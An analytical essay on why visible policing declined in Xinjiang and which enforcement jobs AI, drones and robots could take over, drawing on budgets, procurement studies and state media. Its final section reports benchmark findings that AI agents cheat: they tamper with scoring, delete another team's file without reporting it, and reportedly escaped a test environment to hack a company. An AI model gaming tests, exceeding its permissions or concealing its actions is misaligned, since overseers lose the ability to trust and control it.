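Even a new count of recruitment adverts would leave the size of the force uncertain, because it wouldn't show how many police had left. Zenz estimated that Xinjiang had 112,900 police in 2017 and assumed that 3 percent left each year. At that rate, if Xinjiang had hired nobody after 2017, about 88,500 would remain in 2025. If 10 percent left each year, about 48,600 would remain, well under half the 2017 force.

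An empty police station does not mean that its officers lost their jobs. Chen Quanguo's 7,629 convenience police stations would have needed about 96,000 people at full strength. If half of the stations closed (a hypothetical share), about 48,000 people would have needed other work, and the government could have reassigned them to work in prisons, villages or pandemic control.

Some evidence also suggests that officials wanted the old system to continue. Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, toured Xinjiang in 2021 and watched police respond to an alarm in less than a minute. He said that the region's grid-style checkpoints should be "comprehensively strengthened", according to The China Project's *In Xinjiang, a new normal under a new chief* (2022), and he repeated the speech in early 2022. The response he watched may have been a demonstration. If it was typical, officers still had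 to be stationed close by, as they had been in 2017.

Security budgets are hard to use as a measure of staffing because they include construction. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* found that the budget items covering nearly all security-related construction rose by almost 20 billion yuan, or 213 percent, in 2017. Once the camps and prisons were finished, security spending could have fallen by billions of yuan without any officers losing their jobs. Researchers would need figures over time that separate wages from construction to learn how staffing changed.

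### Policing under Ma Xingrui and Chen Xiaojiang

Ma Xingrui, an engineer by training and a former governor of Guangdong, replaced Chen Quanguo in December 2021. Writing in Foreign Policy, Zenz credits Ma with abolishing the most visible police tactics and temporarily relaxing some social controls. The Associated Press had found many checkpoints gone before Ma arrived, so he probably continued a change that was already under way.

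One of the first changes residents noticed under Ma was at petrol stations. For years, passengers had to get out and wait on the pavement behind razor wire while the driver bought fuel. In January 2022 they could stay in the car, though drivers apparently still had to scan their faces and identity cards. Dropping the rule probably saved some work for the staff who had kept passengers out, but it required no new equipment.

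In early 2023 local authorities in the Uyghur south received quotas for short detentions. Officials detained people for up to 15 days for offences such as owning dumbbells or declining unpaid communal labour. Zhang Yabo, the former Hotan policeman, took part. Other witnesses told Zenz of a parallel wave of arrests in Urumqi after the protests against COVID lockdowns.

Short detentions require much less labour per person than the camps did, and this saving had nothing to do with technology. The camps required at least a year of political education, so one place could hold at most one person a year. With 15-day detentions, the same place can hold 24 people in turn over a year. The authorities could therefore frighten many more people with the same number of guards, although they also needed officers to find and arrest them.

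Village committees applied much of the pressure. According to Zhang, villagers who resisted a government work assignment faced extra Mandarin lessons, unpaid labour and repeated home visits by cadres. Committees also summoned people to daily meetings that could last until two or three in the morning, which required someone to stay up with them. Villagers who kept refusing could end up in short-term detention. According to official reports, there had been 3.4 million such labour transfers by 2025, involving more than 3 million people.

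Zenz describes this as a move from "despotic" power, which relies on open violence, to "infrastructural" power, the state's ability to reach into society through routine administration. That may describe the change well, but routine administration also requires staff. A village official who threatens someone at a meeting is doing enforcement work, though a count of police would not include him.

Chen Xiaojiang replaced Ma in July 2025, and Ma is now under investigation for corruption. Little is known about policing under the new secretary, and Zhang cannot describe it because he left the police in 2023. Gabriel's trip suggests that a foreigner could still travel alone through the Uyghur south in 2026. Gabriel also reports that the government had stepped up tours for foreign influencers that year, so it may have allowed easy travel partly for publicity.

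### What Xinjiang's agencies bought

The research group C4ADS published two studies of government records in 2026. The larger study of police purchases, *Monitoring the Frontier*, came out in September. Tatlow and Feng report that its dataset contains 346,298 procurement records from five administrations, including 112,077 from Xinjiang between September 2020 and April 2025. Another 21,572 came from the Production and Construction Corps.

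The researchers searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data". They flagged a contract only if it contained at least two of these terms, because a single term might appear in an order for school computers. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that they flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed police as the buyer. The leading supplier, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had 14 contracts, and China Mobile's Xinjiang branch had ten.

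Only about one in 300 of Xinjiang's records passed this filter, and the police contracts average one a month for the whole region. The true number of police purchases must be higher. C4ADS acknowledges that the authorities may not publish the most sensitive contracts, and a plain order for replacement cameras might not contain two of the search terms.

According to Kondi, C4ADS found that police were the main buyers across the regions it studied and were acquiring AI-enabled biometric equipment. In Xinjiang, however, police were the named buyer in only 15 percent of flagged contracts. Other public bodies must have bought most of the rest, so the contracts are weak evidence of whether police staffing changed.

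*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, May 2026) looked for data centres among some 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved. Its most detailed example is a vocational school in Yanqi county, run by the Production and Construction Corps. In October 2024 the school ordered a 796,900-yuan system with 15 face-recognition devices, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each can identify a face in under 0.2 seconds. If a student breaks curfew, the system automatically sends an alert with a photo and the student's details.

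Such a system could plausibly replace staff who checked students at the doors. Its price would pay about 14 police assistants for one year at the 4,700 yuan a month that Xinjiang advertised in 2017. If it eliminated five such posts, the savings would cover its price in under three years. But the school still needs someone to deal with students who are out after curfew, and it may never have had five people at the doors.

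The project documents give "dormitory management" as the purpose, and none of the contracts described in *Hardwired Repression* lists saving labour as an aim. The main findings of *Monitoring the Frontier* cover buyers, suppliers and sanctions, not staff numbers. *Hardwired Repression* says the Party is shifting from informants to AI-enabled surveillance. That may be true, but a list of purchases cannot show whether the number of informants fell.

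A contract also proves only that an agency agreed to buy something. The equipment may arrive late, fail to connect to older systems or break down and go unrepaired. Even equipment in daily use may only replace an older version. Police bodies in Xinjiang bought at least 481 American hard drives in early to mid 2022, according to Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens*. They might have been expanding their video storage or replacing worn-out drives.

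Some contracts transfer work to companies instead of eliminating it. China Telecom's Xinjiang branch agreed to build a server facility for a statistics bureau of the Corps and to do routine maintenance there for four years. If police departments make similar agreements, company technicians do some of the surveillance work, and police headcounts do not include them.

### Why fewer police were on the streets

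There is some indirect evidence that machines replaced the police. Agencies kept buying surveillance equipment while checkpoints disappeared, and *AI-tocracy* found that AI purchases elsewhere in China were associated with less hiring for patrols. The petrol stations also kept their scanners after relaxing the rules for passengers.

But the traveller in Global Voices found that the scanners had disappeared from parks and markets along with the checkpoints. If scanners had replaced the guards, they would probably have stayed. The Associated Press also saw fewer cameras. Less conspicuous equipment, such as phone monitoring or smaller cameras, may have taken over. But many of the old checkpoints had already used face recognition and still needed guards. Something else must have changed by 2021, either how well the equipment worked or how many people the government wanted to stop.

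According to Zhang, the authorities still had the last mosque in his area guarded around the clock in 2023 to keep villagers out. This takes at least four full-time guards, and a lock, a camera and an alarm could probably have replaced most of their labour.

Mass imprisonment and fear are a better explanation. Courts in Xinjiang sentenced more than half a million people to prison between 2017 and 2021. If nearly all of them were Turkic Muslims, they made up almost 4 percent of that population, counting children. Zhang estimates that at least half of the people released from camps in his area later went to prison. A government that has locked up most of the people it distrusts has less reason to search everyone else in the street.

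The residents who remained also did some of the policing themselves, without an officer having to be nearby. When the Associated Press reporter told a bicycle seller that he was a foreigner, the seller looked alarmed and began to dial the police. The 2023 detentions may have helped sustain this fear after the camps closed.

Imprisonment still requires labour, however. If 300,000 people are in prison at once and each guard looks after ten of them (both invented figures), the prisons need 30,000 guards. The Associated Press saw huge new permanent prisons, many of them deep in the countryside. Some of the assistants who used to stand at checkpoints may now work in these prisons, out of sight of visitors.

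The work may also have moved to cadres. This fits Zhang's description of late-night meetings and home visits, and the Associated Press watched a Han cadre instruct villagers to tell reporters that they knew nothing. But more than a million cadres were already visiting homes when police numbers were at their highest. Showing that cadres replaced police would require evidence that they worked more hours after 2019. They may just have become more noticeable once the checkpoints were gone. Employers may also do some of the watching now, since The China Project refers to "securitized factories".

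Budget pressure is the hardest explanation to judge. Urumqi's total public spending fell 29 percent, from 66.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 46.6 billion in 2024, according to CEIC's *China General Public Budget Revenue & Expenditure*, a commercial database. The figure covers everything from schools to roads, so it does not show that police funding fell, but a city under that much financial pressure would have had good reason to cut thousands of police assistants.

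Xinjiang as a whole depends on money from Beijing. In 2023 the region raised 194.5 billion yuan, spent 603.3 billion and received 439.0 billion from the central government, according to the Xinjiang Department of Finance's table of transfers for 2023 (2024). The regional government increased its transfers to local governments by 12 percent that year, according to the department's report on the 2023 accounts (2024). Part of the increase was for cotton subsidies and public employees' bonuses, so the increase did not necessarily help pay for policing.

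Central transfers then fell by 37.2 billion yuan in 2024, or 8.5 percent. The department's explanation of the 2024 transfers (2025) attributes this to one-off payments, such as pandemic subsidies, that had raised the 2023 total. But the payments it lists total only about 16 billion yuan, less than half the fall. The department's report on the first half of 2024 puts local government debt at 903.8 billion yuan, more than four times the region's 2023 revenue, although revenue was growing quickly.

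These figures are consistent with local shortages, but not with a region-wide financial crisis that forced the police off the streets by 2021. A government desperate for money is unlikely to have sent a dozen cars after a journalist. Beijing also pays for most of Xinjiang's budget, so the number of police is largely a political choice.

The authorities may also have wanted the region to look normal. The Associated Press suggests that they may have eased controls because of foreign criticism and sanctions, or because Beijing thought it had subdued the population. A wish to impress tourists and investors would explain why guards, razor wire and visible cameras disappeared together, whereas replacing guards with machines would not. Imprisonment and fear could have made it safe to remove them. Together, these explanations fit the evidence best, though machines may still have made the decision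 easier.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be local, because each explanation predicts that police stations would close first in different places.

| Explanation | Where stations would close first | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replaced police | Where new equipment had just come into use | As many checks as before, with fewer staff |
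| Imprisonment and fear reduced the need | Where courts had imprisoned the most people | Fewer checks of any kind, and more prison guards |
| Work moved to cadres | Where more officials were posted to villages | Little change in the combined hours of police and cadres |
| Money ran short | Where local budgets had fallen most | Late wages and fewer equipment purchases |

The same counties may have had the most prisoners, cameras and cadres, so researchers would also need to know when police stations closed and when cameras began working. If a county closed its stations a year before its new cameras worked, the cameras cannot have replaced the officers, though officials may have closed the stations because they expected the cameras soon.

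County budgets could provide some of this information. Qira County's 2018 budget gave the number of assistant police and how many of them were assigned to camps. A similar document from 2023 would show whether the county had dismissed its assistant police or moved them, and comparing it with cadre rosters would show whether other officials had taken over their work.

Police logs would be better still. If a newer leak like the Urumqi database showed that officers made half as many checkpoint stops as before while automatic face scans doubled, that would be good evidence of substitution, especially if the police still caught about as many people. If stops and scans had both fallen, the police were probably just checking fewer people.

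## Which enforcement jobs current AI and robots could take over

Police had disappeared from Xinjiang's streets by 2021, before useful language models became widely available around 2022, so AI that could read and write was not the reason. Software can now do office work that it couldn't do during the mass internments. But most of Xinjiang's recruits did not work in offices, and there is much less evidence of machines taking over checkpoints, patrols and guard duty.

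| Task | In use in China | Ordered, shown or planned | Still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Face recognition, police drones, border scanners | Cameras that read heart rate and blood pressure | Home visits, questioning, many checkpoint searches |
| Analysing it | Automatic censorship, language models in police data systems | Crowd alarms, monitoring of Uyghur and other minority languages | Satire, coded speech, new political topics |
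| Deciding whom to act against | Software that recommends arrests, charges and sentences | AI-drafted judgments in every kind of court case | Signing the decision and answering for it |
| Acting | Traffic robots, automatic tracking of prisoners | Automatic fines | Arrests, house searches, transport, most guarding |
| Persuading or indoctrinating | Feeds that promote party content, AI treatment plans for inmates | More propaganda written by AI | Family stays, compulsory classes and meetings |

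### Watching and reading

*The party's AI*, an ASPI report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), surveys the new systems using police announcements, tenders and job adverts from across China. It warns that agencies and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some capabilities may be only marketing. The survey is therefore better evidence of what officials want than of whether the systems work.

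By 2021, the "City Brain" in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, was receiving data from at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, ordered software to spot illegal parking and street vendors, and to raise an alarm when a crowd gathers. According to the order, the system would "completely overturn" the old practice of watching screens and patrolling streets by hand. Unlike the Xinjiang contracts that Kondi describes, this is a clear sign that an agency wanted machines to replace patrols. But it is only a promise in a purchasing document, and most of the offences it lists are minor.

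More serious cases still need officers. In 2020 Hangzhou's police system recognised a fugitive on the street, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

Many local police forces announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek, a large language model made in China, to their data systems. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, said their system analyses the movements of suspects and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues judge that such uses are still at an early stage.

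A language model's main advantage over the IJOP of 2017 is that it can read ordinary prose, such as the notes cadres wrote after staying with families. Suppose each of 1.1 million cadres wrote one page per stay, six times a year. At 20 pages an hour, reading all 6.6 million pages would take 330,000 hours, or about 165 full-time clerks. A model could replace all of them, but this would save very little labour compared with the work of the visits. Probably nobody read most of the notes in 2017, so a model that read them all would probably produce more flags for officers to follow up.

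Online censorship is the most automated of these jobs. AI now does much of the work and can delete banned material within seconds. Yet in more than 100 job adverts reviewed by Ryan and colleagues, companies still sought human censors with qualities such as "political acumen", most commonly for 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. The recruits handle satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what the Party considers sensitive. They also correct the software's mistakes, which helps to train it.

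These adverts show that the job still exists, but not how many censors a million posts require. That number may have fallen a great deal, with companies still hiring because people post so much more. Ryan and colleagues expect the remaining need for human reviewers to shrink. *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) points to an "authoritarian data problem" that limits the software. It seems plausible that people who fear punishment stop writing what they think, which leaves less candid text for training a model.

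### The Ethnic Unity Law and minority languages

Chinese models have been much weaker in Uyghur than in Mandarin, which matters more since the law on promoting ethnic unity took effect in mid-2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad.

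China has about 125 million ethnic minority people. Monitoring them all at the ratio in Urumqi's grids, one worker for every 47 residents, would take about 2.7 million workers. That would be very expensive, but the Party sent more than a million cadres into homes in Xinjiang alone. Even 2.7 million workers could not hear what parents tell their children at dinner, and neither could AI without a microphone in the room. A government can also punish a few families and let the others hear about it. The argument holds if Beijing wants to check everyone's speech all the time, but it is much weaker if Beijing mainly wants people to be afraid.

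Oliver Lopez, the student who did the research, also tested commercial AI models by asking for hate speech in minority languages. The models wrote it in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian, although China has banned online incitement of ethnic hatred since 2017. Lopez concludes that AI cannot yet do all the policing the law requires. The state is making progress in building minority-language data, but it is not reaching the models that people use.

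The tests are reasonable evidence about the safeguards on commercial chatbots, but weaker evidence about police software. They show whether a model will agree to write hate speech, whereas a censor needs a model that can recognise forbidden speech written by other people. A model that writes insults in Kazakh must know at least some Kazakh, and its developers may have done little safety training in a language with few customers. The police could also use a different model.

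The state is building such systems. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory aims to build a platform that monitors public opinion in text, pictures and video. Ryan and colleagues also describe a DeepSeek service for residents of Khorgos, on Xinjiang's border with Kazakhstan, which can respond in Uyghur and Kazakh. Answering a question about a permit is easier than recognising a veiled complaint, but the service suggests that the language gap was already narrowing in 2025.

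Good machine translation could affect whom the Xinjiang government hires as well as how many. It recruited thousands of Uyghur assistants whom it did not trust with guns. With live translation, Han officers could question a Uyghur family without a Uyghur colleague. But they would still not know the village, which Wang Yongzhi saw as a weakness of the outsiders sent to Yarkand.

### Why officials still sign

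In 2022 China's highest court ordered all courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025, but said AI would only assist and never make rulings. The software can still greatly influence the result. Shanghai's 206 System, built by the company iFlyTek, can review whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and rate how dangerous the person is. Two academics with inside access found that its recommendations drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

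Shanghai's prosecutors also use a newer system based on language models. A prosecutor who disagrees with its recommendation to prosecute, or who prefers probation when it recommends prison, has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. These are the two examples in the official description, and in both the prosecutor wants to be more lenient than the system. Agreeing with the system takes no extra work, so a tired or nervous prosecutor has good reason to agree.

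A system that required a written reason for each release would do more to keep officials loyal than to save labour. Wang released 7,000 people before the party stopped him. Such a system would have made those releases much harder to hide, provided his own staff could not switch it off.

AI also saves some labour. Anhui province says its system cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50 to 70 percent. In the earlier staffing example, 125 of 3,875 workers reviewed flags. Cutting their review time by 60 percent would save 75 jobs, or about 2 percent of the workforce.

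Keeping a human signature takes little labour. If an official spent five minutes on each name, the 24,412 people whom the IJOP listed in one week of June 2017 would take about 2,034 hours, or one week's work for 51 officials working 40 hours each. If a detention causes embarrassment, the Party can punish the official who signed, whereas a mistake by fully automatic software would reflect on whoever ordered it. People can also follow a new political instruction the day it arrives, before anyone has updated the software. These are plausible reasons for the signature, though the court's mandate may also reflect a sincere belief that judges should decide cases.

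Courts are an imperfect guide to Xinjiang, because the camps bypassed them. Early versions of the IJOP wrongly classified some people as high-risk, yet police had orders to follow the system without question, according to Ryan and colleagues. The village records from Qaraqash show that some local officials still used their own judgement. But the government evidently could tolerate software-led decisions where there was no legal procedure to protect.

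### Traffic robots, drones and prison cameras

Hangzhou has put humanoid traffic-police robots on its streets, according to *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026), a South China Morning Post article on a June 2026 police equipment fair in Beijing. Traffic duty is fairly easy for a robot because the road is flat and most drivers want to obey. A person resisting arrest may run, hold on to a door frame or have a child in their arms, so success at traffic duty is weak evidence that a robot could detain anyone.

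Companies at the fair said their products could help police forces that are short of frontline officers manage with fewer people. One company, Tiandy, showed a camera that it says can measure the heart rate and blood pressure of six people at once in about ten seconds. This might save some of the work of checking on people waiting for interrogation. Tiandy also says its technology can flag an officer who leaves a detainee unattended or conducts an interrogation alone. That would help superiors control the police, but it would also enforce a rule that requires two officers where one might have been enough.

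Drones could save more labour. Police in the city of Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres, or about 7.5 square kilometres each. A drone waiting at the centre of a square that size would be at most 1.9 kilometres from any incident in it and, at 54 kilometres an hour, would arrive in about two minutes. That is within the one to three minutes that Zhao Kezhi praised in Xinjiang, although a drone can only film, follow and perhaps give orders through a loudspeaker.

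Still, a government that had drones might accept a slower response from its officers. The area an officer can reach grows with the square of the travel time, so allowing two minutes instead of one would cut the number of stations needed to a quarter. Xinjiang's 7,629 convenience police stations would become about 1,900, and full staffing would fall from 96,000 to 24,000. This estimate is purely geometric and assumes evenly spread stations. Chen Quanguo demanded such fast responses even though Urumqi already had plenty of cameras. Drones can follow people beyond a camera's view, but the reduction would depend mainly on whether a leader like Chen would accept slower responses.

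Prisons may be easier to automate than streets, because inmates cannot leave. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. Some track inmates' locations continuously, and Panyu Prison in Guangzhou uses face recognition for roll calls. If Panyu's system classifies a prisoner as angry, it alerts staff and a psychologist intervenes, so the system reduces the work of counting prisoners but adds work for psychologists. Since Xinjiang has moved so many people into prisons, saving staff time there could matter more than saving more of it at checkpoints. Guards would still have to move prisoners and break up fights.

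### Automated border checks

Border posts do much the same work as Xinjiang's checkpoints. China Daily's *High-tech methods refine border checkpoint work* (2026) reports that officers at Mukang, in Yunnan province, now use a "smart inspection system" to screen vehicles and passengers. When one officer, Gao Yanping, started there in 2007, he had to bend down repeatedly to look under vehicles and sometimes worked ten-hour shifts.

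Even with this equipment, regular and assistant police at Mukang were still checking people, vehicles and goods during the national holiday in October 2026, according to a Xinhua report on the checkpoint's 48-year history (Zhou and Wang, 2026). Both articles come from state media, which tend to praise both modern equipment and hard-working police, and neither shows whether the checkpoint needs fewer staff than before.

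The rail crossing at Manzhouli, on the Russian border, is a better example of the work automation can and cannot save. Officers used to climb over icy carriages to inspect them. Cameras now help them examine trains from every side, and they still board each train, but once instead of twice. The average inspection takes less than ten minutes, according to a People's Public Security News article on ten-minute train clearance at Manzhouli (2026).

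In 2025, 4,867 China–Europe freight trains passed through the station. At ten minutes each, inspecting them all would take about 811 hours, or fewer than 4,100 officer-hours with five officers per train. But the station keeps officers on duty day and night, and staffing a single post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. Halving the inspection time again would therefore save little labour as long as somebody has to be there when a train arrives. The officers also have other trains and duties, so they are not necessarily idle between these inspections.

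### Teaching and persuading

AI could probably do much of the teaching in a camp. It can drill one person in Mandarin for hours and mark every answer, which a teacher with a full classroom can't do. Chinese platforms' recommendation systems already promote party-approved content. Lopez and Ottinger also say that AI can help enforce the law by producing the content the government wants people to see.

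Authorities are trying out AI and virtual reality in work with individual prisoners and people in compulsory drug treatment. Fujian's prison administration said in 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their family background, communications and risk assessments, and to plan their rehabilitation. A Shanghai treatment centre uses virtual reality for aversion therapy. Officials say these systems work well, but they are promoting their own projects.

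Software cannot keep an unwilling person in the room, so a detainee in front of a screen still needs a guard outside. A villager can also ignore an app more easily than a cadre at the kitchen table. The Party might keep sending cadres even if software could do their work, because their participation was a goal in itself.

### Whether AI agents would be reliable enforcers

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, can shirk much as an official can. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

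*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and achieving the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

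An AI agent that police ordered to clear a backlog of flags might similarly mark them all as investigated. If agents reviewed the 10,000 monthly flags in the staffing example and cheated at the rates in the test, the best model would mishandle 80 cases a month and the worst 6,280. Xinjiang's human enforcers also faked their work, but nobody knows how often, so we can't tell which of these models would do so less.

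The test is also an imperfect guide to policing. Police software might allow an agent only a few fixed steps, leaving less room for cheating. But Chinese police would most likely use Chinese models, and open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's report on the results (2026). The low cheating rates of the leading American models may therefore be of little use to Beijing. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that strict warnings to 22 models cut cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, so instructions help only partly.

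Cheating, such as inventing a suspect, is also different from siding with suspects, which is the disloyalty that rulers fear most. A dishonest agent could be good enough for frightening people, but it would be much less useful for finding the few people who were really organising a protest.

A ruler would probably not want a prison's locks controlled by an AI agent that might seriously misbehave. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to an evaluation. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that even small-scale cheating is a warning about what a model might do when more is at stake.

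Copies of a model also tend to share its faults. If one assistant officer skips his visits, his colleagues may still make theirs, but a flaw in a model could affect every case at once. But a government can test a model thousands of times before using it and correct every copy together, neither of which it can do with 100,000 policemen. So an autocrat could reasonably use imperfect agents to read reports, where staff can recheck a sample, long before he trusted them with weapons.

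### Which gaps could close soon

Software's gaps in language and judgement, such as missing Uyghur satire, may close within a few years. The survey by Ryan and colleagues covers the years up to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Reliability also varies widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of Gray Swan's runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the two may differ in size as well as age.

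Better software alone would probably replace the most labour in people's homes. The family stays took roughly as much labour as 132,000 full-time jobs. Urumqi's police had already forced residents to install an app that searched their phones. A similar app could use the microphone and a model that understood Uyghur to listen to families between visits or instead of them. It would run on phones people already own and require no robots. Families could leave the phone in another room, but they might be afraid to.

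Physical work will probably change more slowly, even if AI progresses quickly, because people have to build, install and repair the machines. China's customs agency aims to have intelligent inspection equipment at more than 90 percent of ports by 2030, according to *China to accelerate smart customs upgrades, expand global partnerships* (2026). That target is about four years away, even though the equipment examines goods at fixed sites, which is much easier than searching a farmhouse.

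Cost is another obstacle. Xinjiang advertised assistant police jobs at about $680 a month in 2017, which is $4.25 an hour for a 160-hour month and less than $2 an hour for the 84-hour weeks some officers worked. Forethought's rough estimate for running a humanoid robot was $18 an hour, so even a robot that could do everything an assistant did would have cost at least four times as much. If mass production brings the price below $1 an hour, as Forethought thinks it might, the robot would be cheaper than even an assistant working 84 hours a week.
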